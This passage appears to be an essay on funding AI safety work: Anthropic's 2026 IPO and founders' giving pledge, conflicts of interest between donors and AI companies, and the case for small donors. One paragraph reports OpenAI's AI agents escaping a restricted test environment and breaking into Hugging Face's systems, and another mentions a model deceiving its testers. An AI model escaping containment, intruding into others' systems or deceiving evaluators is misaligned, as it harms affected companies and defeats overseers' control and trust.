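The next very large gifts will probably come from shareholders in AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund.

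Nan Ransohoff, who works at Stripe, estimated in May how much such fortunes might add to American giving. She valued the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If these donors gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually. Five percent of this would equal the total that Manifund expects philanthropists to give to AI safety in 2026. A hundred million people giving a dollar each per year would raise about as much annually as these donors would give in one day.

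The money may never arrive on that scale. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders can take back their pledge and that its value depends on the share price. In October the pledge was worth just under $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). By late November Anthropic's value had fallen from $1.5 trillion at the offering towards $1 trillion, at which the pledge would be worth about $75 billion. Global health and animal welfare charities are also hoping for a share.

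Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, small gifts could be unusually useful to a group that might otherwise close. A gift to a reserve that the group won't spend until 2028 looks less useful, since the group may have much richer supporters by then.

Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts, with up to three dollars for each dollar given. If 1,000 of its more than 5,000 employees gave $500 each and received the full match, the total would be $2 million, about as much as Lightcone's first drive raised. But all 1,000 small donors would work for one company, which would supply most of the money.

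### Is the movement too close to the industry?

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and he wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. If he is right, large donors from the movement may fund much research on AI's dangers but avoid the campaigns most likely to hurt the companies.

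Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has disclosed that she owns a significant stake in the company. He objects when people infer from this that he agrees with Anthropic on everything. Joe Carlsmith spent more than six years at Open Philanthropy before leaving to help design Claude's character. He explains the move in Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see his shares in it lose value, but he acknowledged that the shares might still distort his judgement.

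Campos and Schiff compare the field's ties with company leaders to close friendships between environmental activists and oil executives. They think these ties have helped the field win the leaders' support, but may also limit what its main organisations can fund.

#### Who pays for the investigators?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to investigate. Coefficient had granted Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November. TNW argues that as more such money comes from AI shares, funding for independent scrutiny will rise and fall with the value of the companies being examined. After a crash, investigators could lose their budgets just as companies cut their own safety spending.

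Kevin Bass (2026) goes much further, claiming in a post on X that Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that METR and other groups could not afford to let the company fail. He says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but a funder's financial interest doesn't put it there, even if his figures are right. That interest is a good reason for somebody without it to check METR's work, but it doesn't show that any of METR's findings are wrong.

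Bass thinks the money makes these groups exaggerate the danger of AI. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, also questions the independence of the groups behind such warnings. Williams worries about nearly the opposite, that the movement is too friendly to the industry to stop it. A group could have both faults by exaggerating the danger of AI in general while going easy on Anthropic.

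#### Evidence that critics can still speak

Several people and groups with ties to the field have criticized Anthropic. The day before the company sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, which has received money from effective altruist donors, signed a statement accusing it of recklessly trying to build AI that improves itself. The center announced its decision to sign in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the sale. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

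Anthropic replied that it wants to show a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that its competitors have to compete on safety. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He thinks philanthropists should pay for scrutiny because governments move slowly and the companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

The public criticism shows that ties to the industry don't silence everyone. But nobody can count the proposals researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal, or the criticisms people withheld because they hoped to work at Anthropic. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers cited the worry about withheld criticism as a reason to fund safety researchers outside the companies, though they thought their fund was much too small to be an adequate counterweight.

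Some critics object more to who the donors are than to their ties. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, dislikes the idea of a company full of newly rich people who follow or sympathise with the movement. More small donors would meet both his objection and Williams's if they came from outside the movement, but recruiting them from LessWrong would do little for either.

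### What the public might want in return

Small donors would bring pressures of their own. A group that depends on thousands of people responding to its emails will notice which ones get responses. Evidence that a model deceived its testers makes a much better fundraising email than six months of testing that found nothing alarming, though the second result may be just as important. A foundation can pay for both because it agrees to the work before the results are known.

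The public may also prefer different work. People who join over lost jobs or children's use of chatbots could push a group towards those subjects, as some PauseAI recruits might. That would be reasonable for an organisation that represents its members, but not for one that promised earlier donors it would study how to control superintelligent AI. Few people would stay interested for the years a research programme can take, as the ALS Association found after the Ice Bucket Challenge ended.

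#### Causes led by experts and causes led by crowds

Campos and Schiff trace some of AI safety's dependence on rich donors to its founders, who presented it mainly as a technical problem for researchers to solve. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented theirs as social problems early on, so an ordinary supporter could eat less meat, recycle at work or join a protest. People who worry about AI but can't do computer science have had less to do, and people who have never taken part in a cause are less likely to give to it.

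Campos and Schiff think a broader base of donors might make the field more resilient, and that public support would also bring protesters, student groups and calls to politicians. One of their examples is Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with few resources. He used advertisements and demonstrations to threaten the reputations of companies such as Revlon, while talking regularly with their employees about what they could change. Funders with friends at AI companies may be uncomfortable paying for campaigns that threaten those companies' reputations, so small donors could be especially useful in funding them.

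Radical campaigners can also make moderate ones look more reasonable to a company or government, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. Campos and Schiff note that radicals can also make moderates look less reasonable, and that researchers still disagree about the effect. A laboratory that needs a company's permission to study its models could lose access if the company associates it with protesters. This is a reason to keep campaigns and research in separate organisations, even if some of the same people give to both.

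#### Who checks the work?

A foundation that supplies most of a group's money can demand budgets and results. But Karnofsky also saw that a group that depends on one funder worries about annoying it and has nobody else to turn to if the funder leaves, so the funder can end up almost managing the group.

Five thousand people giving $20 each will hardly ever hold an organization's staff to account. Few of them will read the accounts, and none can change much by leaving, so the staff are free to make good or bad decisions. Published budgets help if at least a few people read them. These donors could also elect part of the board, though they would need to know something about the candidates.

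A group can raise money from both small and large donors. Suppose it spends $1 million a year but could keep its most important staff for $300,000. If 600 people gave $500 each, it could survive the loss of its main funder while it looked for another, and could risk publishing something that the funder disliked. Lightcone's first fundraising drive had about that many donors, though on average they gave seven times as much.
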